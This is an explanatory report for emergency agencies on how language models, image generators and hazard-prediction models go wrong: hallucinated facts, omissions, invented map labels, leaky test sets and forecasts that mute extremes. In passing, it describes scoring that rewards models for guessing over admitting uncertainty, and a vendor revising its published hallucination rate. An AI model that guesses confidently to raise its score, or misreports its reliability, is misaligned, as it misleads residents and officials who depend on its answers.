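Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit. On those nine, a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when uncertain, so a developer who wants a high ranking has a reason to prefer the model that guesses.

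The arithmetic is sound, but the claim that scoring explains why hallucinations persist is harder to establish. Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and they attribute much of the problem to tests the whole field uses. They do cite one suggestive finding from OpenAI, that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training.

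Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would match the harm it does. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for a general test, because the harm depends on the use. But an emergency office knows how it will use the model. If a wrong evacuation route would do far more harm than a blank that an employee has to fill in, the office can choose a heavy penalty when it compares products.

### Four kinds of error

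A language model can state a false fact, depart from a document it was given, leave out something important or go along with a mistaken request, and each of these errors calls for a different check.

False statements of fact are the familiar kind of error. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) distinguish answers that contradict known facts from answers that are made up. An answer that gives Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia contradicts a known fact, while one that names the first person to travel to Mars describes an invented event. A reviewer can catch either error by checking the claim against a reliable source.

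A summary or draft is unfaithful when it contradicts or adds to the document it is based on. If the Weather Service forecast puts a flood crest at midnight and the draft alert puts it at noon, the draft contradicts its source. If the draft adds that schools will close tomorrow, it goes beyond the source. Alansari and Luqman note that such additions can be accurate. They still matter in an alert because the agency would be announcing something that nobody has confirmed. Summaries that paraphrase are more prone to these errors than summaries that copy whole sentences. Translations can also be grammatical but change the meaning, especially in languages with little training text. A reviewer has to compare the output with the original to find unfaithful statements.

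A draft flood alert might correctly give the height and time of the crest but omit the instruction to leave the mill district. This omission isn't a hallucination by the usual definition, and a test that counts only false statements will miss it. To find omissions, a reviewer has to start from the source, or from a list of what an alert must contain, and look for each item in the draft.

Sometimes the mistake is in the request. An employee might ask which bridge to send residents over to leave the district, unaware that the only one closed an hour ago. A model that names that bridge has answered the question as asked. Someone can catch this error only by questioning the premise, which is difficult for the person who wrote the request.

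In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) built a set of 827 Arabic questions, including some with false presuppositions and some with no answer, and tested 17 models on it. Human annotators labelled the responses. The researchers had earlier found that names and numbers triggered hallucinations most often, and emergency alerts consist largely of both. The benchmark can help an agency choose which kinds of question to test, particularly if the agency serves residents who read languages other than English. It does not measure how often models err in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately kept many questions that had caused models to fail.

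### Local, recent and fast-changing facts

Language models have trouble recalling much of what an emergency office needs to say, because local facts are rare in training text. For example, the address of a high school that also serves as a shelter may appear in only one county document, and the name of the culvert that floods first may not appear in any.

A language model's training text ends months before people use it, so a model without access to current information doesn't know about this afternoon's road closures or a shelter that opened at noon. It may have been trained on plenty of text about earlier storms in the same county, so it can easily produce a plausible but outdated answer.

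Language models can get fast-changing facts wrong even when the information is available. An evacuation zone may grow twice in one evening, so a correct answer at 6 p.m. can be dangerously wrong by 8 p.m. Chatbots gave wrong answers during tsunami warnings in 2025, when official alert levels were changing. They make similar errors about opening hours. *Incident 1332* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, links to a September 2025 case in which ChatGPT reportedly gave a couple the wrong hours for a ropeway on Mount Misen in Japan, and they were stranded after their hike.

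### What retrieval, search and abstention can fix

The usual remedy is to give the model the information instead of relying on what it learned in training. In retrieval, software searches a chosen set of documents, such as the county's emergency plan, and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. Web search does the same with the internet. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which these methods reduced hallucinations. A model can easily reproduce a shelter address that appeared only once in its training text if the shelter list is in its input.

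Retrieval leaves four problems. The search may find nothing useful, and a model tuned to guess will still guess. The documents may be wrong, outdated or contradictory. The model may misstate or omit part of what the search returns. And a search based on a mistaken request, such as one about a closed bridge, may return accurate information about the wrong thing. An office can reduce the second problem by restricting the search to official pages and showing when each was updated, but someone has to keep those pages current.

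Software can also look for signs that an answer is unreliable. One method asks the same question several times and flags inconsistent answers, which would have caught the three birthdays. Another uses the probabilities the model assigned to its words. In their survey, Alansari and Luqman find that the first method is weak at detecting subtle factual errors and that the second often fails when the model gives a wrong answer high probability. They conclude that no single method eliminates hallucination and that combinations work best.

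Declining to answer prevents false statements but leaves more questions unanswered. This is worthwhile when a duty officer can phone the shelter instead. It is less helpful to a resident who has no one else to ask at 2 a.m., unless the chatbot also gives the number of a staffed hotline.

### Error rates in late 2026

Models have quickly become better at answering questions from memory. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 such questions on 42 topics, which the testing company Artificial Analysis runs. A model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly, so declining to answer does not lower the score. In the first results, from late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By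 December 2026 the best score was 67, on a revised version that had dropped the questions most models could already answer.

The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly, which also include those it declined to answer or answered only in part. A model that got 99 questions right and one wrong would therefore have a rate of 100 percent, while one that refused every question would have a rate of zero. The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is usually more informative for an agency, and it can be calculated or bounded from the published results.

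| Model | Benchmark version | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65.4% | 63.6% | about 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67.2% | 72.6% | about 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Revised | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Revised | at least 45% | 4.2% | at most about 2.3% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 1.8 percentage points more questions correctly than its predecessor, but also about 1.8 points more wrongly, so its net score did not change (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly and fewer wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives it 79 percent right and a net score of 67, which implies that about 12 percent of its answers were wrong.

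Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is more cautious. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that its 4.2 percent rate was the lowest among models that answered at least 45 percent of the questions correctly. It therefore answered at most about one question in 43 incorrectly, though it may have left up to half unanswered. Fable 5.2 would suit an employee who needs a likely answer and will check it, while Carbon would be safer where nobody checks, as long as people have another source of help when it declines to answer.

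Hallucination rates from different tests are not comparable. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92 percent for its predecessor, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI's launch page listed Astra's rate as 2 percent. Fortune (2026) found that the page had listed 4.2 percent earlier the same day, and that the predecessor's listed rate had also dropped, from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance.

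Models can also be inconsistent, answering a question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test, measures how many easy questions a model gets right every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model did so on 92.4 percent of the test. An office that tries a prompt once and gets a good answer has therefore learned little about how reliable later answers will be.

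None of these tests measures how well a model drafts an alert from an official forecast. That task requires less recall, so false facts may be rarer, but the model can still misstate the forecast or omit parts of it. An agency that wants to know the error rate for its own alerts would have to test the model on them.

### Advice for chemical emergencies

When a tanker overturns, firefighters in the United States look up its cargo in the *Emergency Response Guidebook*, a 400-page manual from the Department of Transportation. *ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025) covers 1,035 hazardous chemicals from the guidebook and tests whether a language model could do part of this work.

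In the first task, models converted one name or code for a chemical into another. For example, the guidebook lists *tert*-butyl alcohol under the number 1120, while a chemist might write its formula, C₄H₁₀O. In the second task, models advised on a fire, a spill or another aspect of an incident. GPT-4 compared the advice with the guidebook and scored each response 0, 0.5 or 1. The third task consisted of 865 multiple-choice questions from practice quizzes on hazardous materials.

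| Model | Converting between chemical formats | Converting to or from common names | Incident advice | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 68.0% | 52.7% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1 | 93.1% | 67.3% | 50.7% | 60.0% |
| Med42 | 88.7% | 61.9% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Phi-4 | 97.2% | 48.7% | 25.2% | 60.0% |
| Phi-3 | 93.7% | 60.0% | 42.7% | 49.0% |
| ChemLLM | 79.9% | 56.8% | 46.3% | 47.3% |

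The gap between the first two columns fits Kalai and colleagues' explanation. Chemical formats follow rules that a model can learn and apply, whereas common names and UN numbers are largely arbitrary and have to be memorised. Firefighters mostly work with the names and numbers. Specialist training did not help much. ChemLLM had trained on seven million chemistry questions and answers but came last on the exam.

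Omissions were the most worrying problem with the advice. Where the guidebook gave a number, such as an evacuation distance, the models gave a number of the right kind only 20 percent of the time. The numbers they did give were often much too high. GPT-4o's numbers were off by an average of twice the correct value, so a distance of 330 feet could become 990. ChemLLM's were off by an average of 120 times the correct value. Excessive distances force responders to clear and guard a much larger area.

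Other responses recommended protective equipment but left out gloves or eye protection. When asked about a sodium superoxide fire, GPT-4o correctly warned against using water and added unrequested advice on evacuation and equipment. Everything in its answer may have been accurate, but the answer was incomplete because it did not mention that containers can explode when heated or that runoff can create a fire or explosion hazard.

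The advice scores are approximate. A member of the research team, an emergency medical technician with hazardous-materials training, reviewed 96 responses to check the judge and agreed with it on 76 to 95 percent of them, depending on the model. But Phi-4 had the worst advice score in the main test and the best in this sample, so the ranking of models may not be reliable.

All six models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since. They also worked without the guidebook, so the test measured what they had memorised. A current model with the guidebook in its input would probably do much better. Surana and colleagues suggest testing that setup next, and an agency would need to check whether it eliminates the omissions as well as the false facts.

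### Why maps and pictures go wrong differently

Image generators learn from pictures and their descriptions. Many start from random visual noise and remove it step by step until the result resembles what the user asked for. Others build the picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. Both kinds produce a picture that looks typical of what was requested. They draw the lettering on a map as part of the picture, so the labels can look convincing without spelling real words. Newer generators spell much better, but they can still put a correctly spelled town name in the wrong place unless the software takes the town's position from map data.

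Errors in pictures are also harder to catch with ordinary tools. An office spellchecker doesn't read the labels in an image, and a reader can't check a shaded wind zone by pasting it into a search engine. A generated map usually fills the whole area and draws definite boundaries, whereas a written answer can leave a gap or include "I don't know". Conventional mapping software avoids the problem by taking names and coordinates from a database and plotting the forecast on top.

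In January 2026, the US National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast map for Camas Prairie, Idaho, with invented place names. The map gave "Orangeotild" a 10 percent chance of high winds and showed weaker gusts at "Whata Bod". Neither place exists, and several other labels were misspelled or in the wrong place, Mellen reported in *'Whata Bod'* for the Washington Post.

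The agency confirmed that the office had used generative AI to make the base map, the background for the forecast. Neither the agency's statement nor Mellen's article mentions anyone comparing the labels with a real map before publication. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to Saturday, 3 January. The post came down on Monday, the day the Post asked about it. The Weather Service said it had quickly corrected the map and published updated posts.

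A forecast from the Rapid City, South Dakota, office the previous November had also contained misspelled place names, along with the logo of Google's Gemini. The agency did not confirm that AI had made that image. It told Mellen that AI was not commonly used in its public material but was not prohibited. John Sokich, who worked at the agency for 45 years, said its policy was to label experimental products and test them rigorously before routine use. He thought the missing label was an oversight. Claire Wardle, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, said that staff who haven't been trained to check place names and logos for hallucinations won't notice the mistake.

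The wind forecast was mild, and anyone who knew the area could see the names were wrong. The Alabama county's "sting jet" graphic of October 2026 was harder to recognise as false. According to Bittle, the meteorologist who told Laura Myers about the error phoned after the county's emergency manager had published the graphic.

The manager's request to the chatbot may have introduced the mistake, because meteorologists generally use "sting jet" for a band of descending wind in certain storms outside the tropics, not in hurricanes. If so, a colleague who checked the graphic against the request would have found nothing wrong. As with the AI-written rainstorm texts in China, the reviewer needed to consult an official forecast or a meteorologist. Most residents would have had no reason to doubt the graphic.

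## Why hazard-prediction models miss or misjudge events

Developers train a hazard-prediction model on past cases. They give it the conditions before each event, such as rainfall and soil moisture, and adjust it until its predictions come close to what happened. They then test it on cases they held back from training. Errors can enter at every stage. The training data may contain few disasters or describe a climate that has since changed, and some of the recorded outcomes may be wrong. The test may be easier than real forecasting. The formula that measures how close a prediction came can also push a model towards forecasts that are too mild.

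### Rare events and a changing climate

Hazard-prediction models are less reliable for severe events because these are rare in their training data, just as language models are least reliable about facts that were rare in their training text. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts that combines observations with a physics-based model. Developers typically use the years from 1979 onwards. A flood with a 1 percent chance of happening in any year has only about a one-in-three chance of occurring at least once in 40 years, so in most places 40 years of data contain no local example of it.

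An AI model trained on global data may have examples of similar weather from elsewhere, even when an event is unprecedented locally. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that Google DeepMind's GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because the storm resembled past extremes in other regions. But it also cites evidence that another AI model, FourCastNet, forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included them. Physics-based models depend less on precedent because the same equations hold at 35°C and 45°C, although modellers have tuned some of the approximations to past weather.

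Climate change makes old data less useful for predicting hazards. Zhang and colleagues compared the weather over land in 2020 with local monthly records from 1979 to 2017 and counted 162,751 new heat records but only 32,991 new cold records. In a stable climate, the two totals would be roughly equal over time. A model trained on data that end in 2017 learns nothing from later records unless its developers retrain it. Zhang and colleagues also suggest adding extreme events from climate simulations to the training data, so that models can learn from plausible disasters that have not happened yet.

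### Missing sensors and faulty labels

Flood-prediction models learn from records of where and when past floods occurred. River gauges provide these records for rivers, but flash floods often hit city streets far from any gauge. According to *Introducing Groundsource* (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026), satellite archives miss floods that happen under cloud or between satellite passes. A disaster database run by the United Nations and the European Commission has only about 10,000 entries, mostly for high-impact events. If nobody recorded a flood, the training data pair heavy rain with no flood, and the model learns not to predict floods from similar rain.

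Missing sensors also limit the data available for forecasts. *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) describes a Google model that estimates whether a flash flood is likely in an urban area within 24 hours. The model uses only weather data that are available worldwide, because much of the Global South lacks the radar-based forecasts and detailed hydrological maps that other warning systems depend on. As a result, it works in squares 20 kilometres across, which is too coarse to show an emergency manager which underpass will flood.

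Errors in the labels used to test a model can make it seem less accurate than it is. *A Novel Method to Evaluate Models on Unreliable, Noisy and Inconsistent Labels* (2026) describes a flood model with a measured precision of 0.52, meaning about half of the flooding it predicted matched the label. Much of the mismatch came from errors in the label, which annotators had drawn from a satellite image. When the researchers compared coarse patches instead of exact outlines, precision rose to 0.80, though a coarser comparison may also hide some of the model's mistakes.

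Google's flash-flood model has a similar problem, because its test counts a correct prediction as a false alarm if no news outlet covered the flood. Zlydenko and Cohen checked 100 alerts per continent by hand and found that many apparent false alarms had been real floods. They also scored the US National Weather Service's flash flood warnings in the same way. The warnings covered 22 percent of the floods in the test, and 44 percent of the warnings matched a recorded flood. The 44 percent figure is too low because the test leaves out unreported floods, but both figures show how hard flash floods are to predict, even in a country with good instruments.

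### Flood records extracted by a language model

To get enough labels, Google used its language model Gemini to extract records of past floods from news articles. Gemini first separates reports of actual floods from warnings and policy discussions. It then works out the date, for example by comparing "last Tuesday" with the day of publication, and identifies the streets or neighbourhoods that flooded so mapping software can locate them. The resulting dataset, Groundsource, contains 2.6 million floods in more than 150 countries since 2000. It includes 85 to 100 percent of the severe floods that the UN and European database recorded between 2020 and 2026.

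With this method, a language model's errors can enter flood forecasts. In Google's manual checks, 60 percent of the extracted events had the right place and time, and 82 percent were accurate enough to be useful, for example because they had the right district or were within a day of the flood's peak. If the checked sample was representative, the other 18 percent amounts to about 470,000 records. *Google turns news reports into data with Gemini to predict flash floods*, from the newsletter alphasignalai, lists cities placed in the wrong country and hallucinated dates among the errors. *Groundsource*, a conference abstract by Zlydenko, Mayo and colleagues (2026), reports about 800,000 events with an estimated precision of 75 percent, presumably for a different version of the data.

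Suppose a street floods after heavy rain on 3 March, but Gemini dates the flood to 13 March, when it was dry. A flood model trained on this record gets two misleading examples, one of heavy rain without a flood and one of a flood without rain. If 18 percent of floods had wrong dates like this, the model could learn that rain which always causes a flood does so only 82 percent of the time. Its forecasts would then understate the danger, even though Gemini's errors were random.

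Uneven news coverage may do more harm, because its effects do not average out. Zlydenko and colleagues acknowledge that their data over-represent recent years, populated places and places with more news coverage. According to alphasignalai, 64 percent of the floods in the data date from 2020 to 2025. The flash-flood model takes urban density as an input, so it could learn that dense districts flood more often when their floods are only reported more often. Google has limited the forecasts to areas with more than 100 people per square kilometre, where news reports are more common.

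Google's tests would reveal only some of these problems. Google measured the model's precision against Groundsource itself, so reproducing a bias in those data could raise the model's score. It measured recall, the share of floods that the model predicted, against the separate UN and European database. This test is more independent, but the database records too few floods in many African countries to estimate recall there.

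No agency can check all 2.6 million extracted floods against their news articles, even though a person can check one within minutes. An emergency manager who receives the forecast sees only the predicted risk and can't tell whether a misread article contributed to it.

The problem also affects systems other than Google's and hazards other than floods. *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) describes a landslide dataset that researchers built by having a language model sort and locate German news articles. The model's sorting and location errors created false events in the dataset. These matter most for countries with few reported landslides, where one false event can distort the record. The model's performance also did not generalize to cold waves and droughts, so testing a model on one hazard is a poor guide to how it will perform on another.

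### Test scores that overstate skill

A test shows how a model will perform on future events only if the test cases are new to it. If information about those cases gets into the training data, a problem called leakage, the score partly measures what the model has memorized. Leakage happens easily with disaster data because a single flood or earthquake supplies many examples, which can end up in both the training and test sets. *Accuracy and efficiency of compact foundation models for surface-water mapping during floods* (2026) uses a benchmark whose 90 official test images come from ten floods that also supplied training images. Another 15 images come from a flood in Bolivia that the models did not train on. An agency judging how such a tool would handle its next flood should give more weight to the Bolivia results, despite the small sample.

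In 2018, Phoebe DeVries and colleagues at Harvard and Google described in *Nature* a deep neural network that predicted where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. They divided the areas around 199 earthquakes into cells and calculated how each earthquake had changed the stress in the rock. The network used these stress changes to estimate which cells would have aftershocks. It scored 0.85 on a measure called AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen cell with an aftershock above one without. Guessing scores 0.5, and the standard stress calculation scored 0.58. *Nature* reported in a news headline that artificial intelligence "nails" aftershock predictions.

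The data scientist Rajiv Shah suspected leakage and argued in *Stand Up for Best Practices* (2019) that the study misused deep learning. His code repository, *aftershocks issues*, shows that the network scored higher on the test data than on its training data, which is unusual. Shah also got similar results with 1,500 rows of data instead of the study's 4.7 million. *Nature* reviewed the complaint and decided not to act. According to Synced (2019), DeVries and co-author Brendan Meade replied that Shah's concerns had no scientific foundation and that their goal had been to gain insight into aftershock patterns.

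A second criticism, separate from leakage, was that deep learning had made a simple problem too complicated (Mignan, 2019, *Forecasting aftershocks*). Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, matched the network's score of 0.85 with a formula that had two adjustable numbers, compared with the network's 13,451. When they replaced the stress calculations with the distance from the fault rupture and the average slip along it, the score rose to 0.86. Seismologists already knew that aftershocks cluster near the rupture and become rarer with distance. *Nature* published a version of the criticism in October 2019.

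The network's probabilities were also unreliable, which the AUC did not reveal. Of the cells it gave at least a 50 percent chance of an aftershock, only 5.4 percent had one. The simple formula did no better. AUC measures only whether a model ranks places in the right order, so a model with very poor calibration can still score high. DeVries and colleagues had trained the network on equal numbers of cells with and without aftershocks, although cells with aftershocks are much rarer in reality.

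Later work on earthquakes has found both leakage and unfair comparisons. Stockman and Lawson (2024), in *EarthquakeNPP*, report that the usual benchmark for one family of neural models contained leakage and left out the region's largest earthquake sequence. On their replacement, none of five neural models beat the standard statistical model, in which each earthquake raises the chance of others nearby. *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (2026) says that purely neural models still do not beat it consistently. In *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026), a neural network's advantage over a simple model disappeared once the simple model could give each area its own base level. An agency considering such a product should therefore ask what the vendor compared it with. (Earthquake alerts are a different technology,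 which detects shaking that has already begun.)

### Why squared error mutes extremes

Even with perfect data and a fair test, a model can hide extremes because of what its developers trained it to do. Many AI weather models issue deterministic forecasts and learn by minimising squared error, which is the difference between forecast and outcome multiplied by itself. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that tomorrow's high will be 30°C and a 10 percent chance that it will be 42°C. For a forecast *f*, the average squared error is

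0.9 × (*f* − 30)² + 0.1 × (*f* − 42)².

This is smallest when *f* equals the mean of the possible outcomes, 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 42 = 31.2°C.

| Forecast | Squared error if the high is 30°C | Squared error if the high is 42°C | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30°C | 0 | 144 | 14.4 |
| 31.2°C | 1.44 | 116.64 | 12.96 |
| 42°C | 144 | 0 | 129.6 |

If the local record is 40°C, a single forecast of 31.2°C does not show a one-in-ten chance of breaking it. A probabilistic forecast would, because about five runs in an ensemble of 50 would reach 42°C. The emergency manager could then decide whether a 10 percent risk justifies opening cooling centres by weighing the consequences of opening them unnecessarily against those of leaving them closed in extreme heat.

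The forecast of 31.2°C is 1.2 degrees too high on nine days out of ten and 10.8 degrees too low on the tenth. These errors cancel out, so the forecast is unbiased over all days but far too low on every record-breaking day. If the hot outcome is instead equally likely to be 41°C or 43°C, the best single value is still 31.2°C, which is 9.8 degrees too low in the first case and 11.8 in the second. The error is larger on days that break the record by more, even though the model's probabilities are exactly right.

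### AI and physics-based models on record-breaking weather

In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether AI models fail at record-breaking weather or only appear to because of this averaging. Zhang and colleagues argued in *Science Advances* in April that the models do fail. They defined a record as a value beyond anything in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month, and collected the heat, cold and wind records over land in 2018 and 2020, including 53,345 wind records in 2020. They then compared three deterministic AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the European Centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast.

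Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three AI models had smaller wind errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every lead time, and its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the old record. The results for 2018 were similar.

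Tandon (2026) reports in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* that Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, called the study a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti, who was not involved, noted that the three AI models are from an older generation and that newer ones are probabilistic. Zhang and colleagues expected the newer models to have similar trouble with record-breaking events because they learn from the same historical data.

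Scoring forecasts only on record-breaking days favours any model that predicts extremes often, because its false alarms fall on other days and are not counted. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. To address it, Zhang and colleagues ran two further checks. In one, they counted false alarms as well as misses, and in the other, they looked only at cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES performed better in both.

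### The objection about unlike forecasts

In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) object that the comparison is between two different kinds of forecast, as do Wessel and colleagues in later work. The three AI models estimate the mean of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one possible course of the weather. In the example above, HRES would forecast either 30°C or 42°C, never the mean of 31.2°C. In the long run it would predict about the right number of records, though often on the wrong days. An AI model trained on squared error would predict none, even if its forecasts contained just as much information about the risk.

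Biegert and colleagues measured that information by statistically converting each model's single-value forecasts into probabilities. For example, if temperatures have often passed 40°C after a forecast of 36°C, a new forecast of 36°C is converted into a substantial chance of passing 40°C. After this conversion, GraphCast outperformed HRES on records for temperature, wind, air pressure and rainfall at every lead time tested, from one to ten days.

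This result shows how useful the forecasts could be after correction. Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion to the same year of data they used to score the forecasts, so an agency should expect smaller gains on new weather. An agency that compares a deterministic AI model's raw temperatures with a fixed warning threshold would still miss records, so Zhang and colleagues' warning applies to that use.

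Averaging also does not explain the whole gap. It should matter least a day or two ahead, when the possible outcomes differ least, but Zhang and colleagues found the widest gap at short lead times. Biegert and colleagues describe a parallel study of records in 2022, in which HRES remained the best model at short lead times even after the conversion, so at least part of its advantage there seems to be real.

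The choice of reference data can also affect which model appears more accurate. Nobody measures the temperature everywhere, so researchers compare forecasts with a reconstruction of the weather. Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5, but HRES against the European Centre's estimate of current conditions, from which HRES starts. HRES still did better when they scored both against the Centre's estimate. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and scored every model against both references. For forecasts two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when the reference was ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when it was the Centre's estimate. HRES kept its lead under both references only on the strength of wind records.

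### Probabilistic models and heat records

In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues avoided the mismatch in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* by comparing ensembles with ensembles. They tested two operational AI models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. All forecasts were for 12 hours to five days ahead. Weather services usually correct a raw ensemble statistically before using it, so the researchers also tested a corrected version of the physics-based ensemble.

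In the table below, a record counts as missed entirely if it was hotter than every run in the ensemble. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a record was broken and 0 if not. The last column is the number of records observed divided by the number the forecast probabilities implied, so a value above 1 means the model predicted too few. The last two columns are for forecasts three days ahead.

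| Ensemble | Heat records missed entirely | Improvement in Brier score for records | Observed records relative to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | 39–45% | (baseline) | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | about 0.97 |

The raw physics-based ensemble entirely missed about two in five heat records. During the July 2022 heatwave, for example, the temperature in London was higher than in any of its runs from forecasts made 36 and 12 hours ahead, while WeatherGen gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred. Statistical correction reduced the share of missed records to about the AI models' level, but the corrected ensemble predicted too many records. A service that already corrects its forecasts would therefore gain mainly better-calibrated probabilities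 from the AI models, rather than far fewer misses. The AI ensembles also had slightly more runs, 56 and 64 compared with 50, which gave them a few more chances to include an extreme.

These figures treat the European Centre's estimate of conditions as the truth. That estimate contains 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5, another estimate, contains 622,799, and only 317,268 records appear in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 instead, the AI models lost much of their lead. The AI models still had better Brier scores for records at 84 hours, when it was daytime over most land, but the physics-based ensemble did better at 72 hours, when it was night.

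The AI models' advantage extends to measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which neither model trained on directly. Against these measurements, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10 percent at 72 hours and 19 percent at 84 hours. But 50 to 52 percent of the station records still exceeded every run of the AI models, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the raw physics-based ensemble. This may be partly because each forecast covers a grid cell up to 28 kilometres across, while a thermometer measures one spot.

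Van Velthoven and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 and three other probabilistic AI models on heat, cold and wind in 2022. Their main score combines the probability of a record with its severity and penalises false alarms. Two days ahead, the AI models improved on the physics-based ensemble by 18–34 percent for heat and 34–41 percent for cold. Ten days ahead, the gains shrank to 2–10 percent for heat and 9–17 percent for cold.

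Some of these gains come from fewer false alarms rather than fewer misses. About 99 percent of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat two days ahead came from cases where no record was broken and the model had correctly given a record a lower probability. Its score on the records that did occur barely changed. The other three models improved in both kinds of cases. Fewer false alarms help emergency managers, but they do not help residents in a heatwave that the forecast missed.

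Evidence on the most extreme heat is limited. When Van Velthoven and colleagues looked at temperatures that beat the old record by more than twice the usual year-to-year variation in the local monthly high, the AI models' advantage grew to between 55 and 62 percent. But the physics-based ensemble had predicted about eight times as many of these events as occurred, so its false alarms accounted for much of the gain. Only 28 such cases occurred, some perhaps in the same heatwave. On a separate measure restricted to those cases, WeatherNext 2 scored about 18 percent worse than the physics-based ensemble.

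Zhang and colleagues expected that probabilistic AI models would also fall behind on records, but this has not held for heat in general. It is still uncertain whether these models are better at predicting the few heatwaves that break records by a wide margin.

### Rain, wind and storm intensity

The results for wind are mixed. Two days ahead, three of the four AI models that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested predicted wind records 16 to 19 percent better than the physics-based ensemble, while the fourth, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, did 29 percent worse. Ten days ahead, two of the three successful models had lost their advantage for winds far beyond the old record, and WeatherNext 2 predicted about five times as many of these events as occurred. The study used wind speeds at two moments a day on a grid with cells up to about 165 kilometres across, so it provides little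 evidence about the brief local gusts that bring down trees and power lines.

Researchers have tested rainfall forecasts the least, although rain is the most important variable for flood warnings. Zhang and colleagues left it out because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases. Biegert and colleagues found that GraphCast had an advantage on rainfall records, but that result depends on the same data and on forecasts the researchers had converted to probabilities. Wessel and colleagues tested only temperature, and Van Velthoven and colleagues tested only temperature and wind. The atmospheric scientist Kyle Hilburn told Tandon that extreme rainfall is difficult both to model and to observe, so better models alone would not resolve the uncertainty about these forecasts.

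A model can predict a tropical cyclone's track accurately but misjudge its intensity. In slides from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which AI models predicted cyclone tracks more accurately than HRES but made larger errors in intensity than operational physics-based forecasts. A county in the storm's path could therefore prepare for a weaker storm than the one that arrives. Official hurricane verification compares models with human forecasters more directly, but a single year's results cannot show how well probabilistic AI models predict storms stronger than any in the historical data, because such storms are too rare.

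## What each kind of error costs in an emergency

An invented shelter address and a missed flood can both endanger people, but an agency's chances of preventing the harm are different for each. Those chances depend on who acts on the AI's output, how soon someone can notice the error, how far it spreads and whether there is time to correct it.

### Who acts on an error, and who can stop it

Residents who ask a chatbot for advice act on its answer without an official reviewing it first. Several officials can question a flood forecast before residents hear of it, although each may assume that someone else has already checked it.

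Few residents will check a chatbot's answer against an official source, so a family given the wrong shelter address may not discover the error until they arrive and find the door locked. People can't tell that a flood warning was a false alarm until the danger period has passed, or that a flood was missed until the water arrives.

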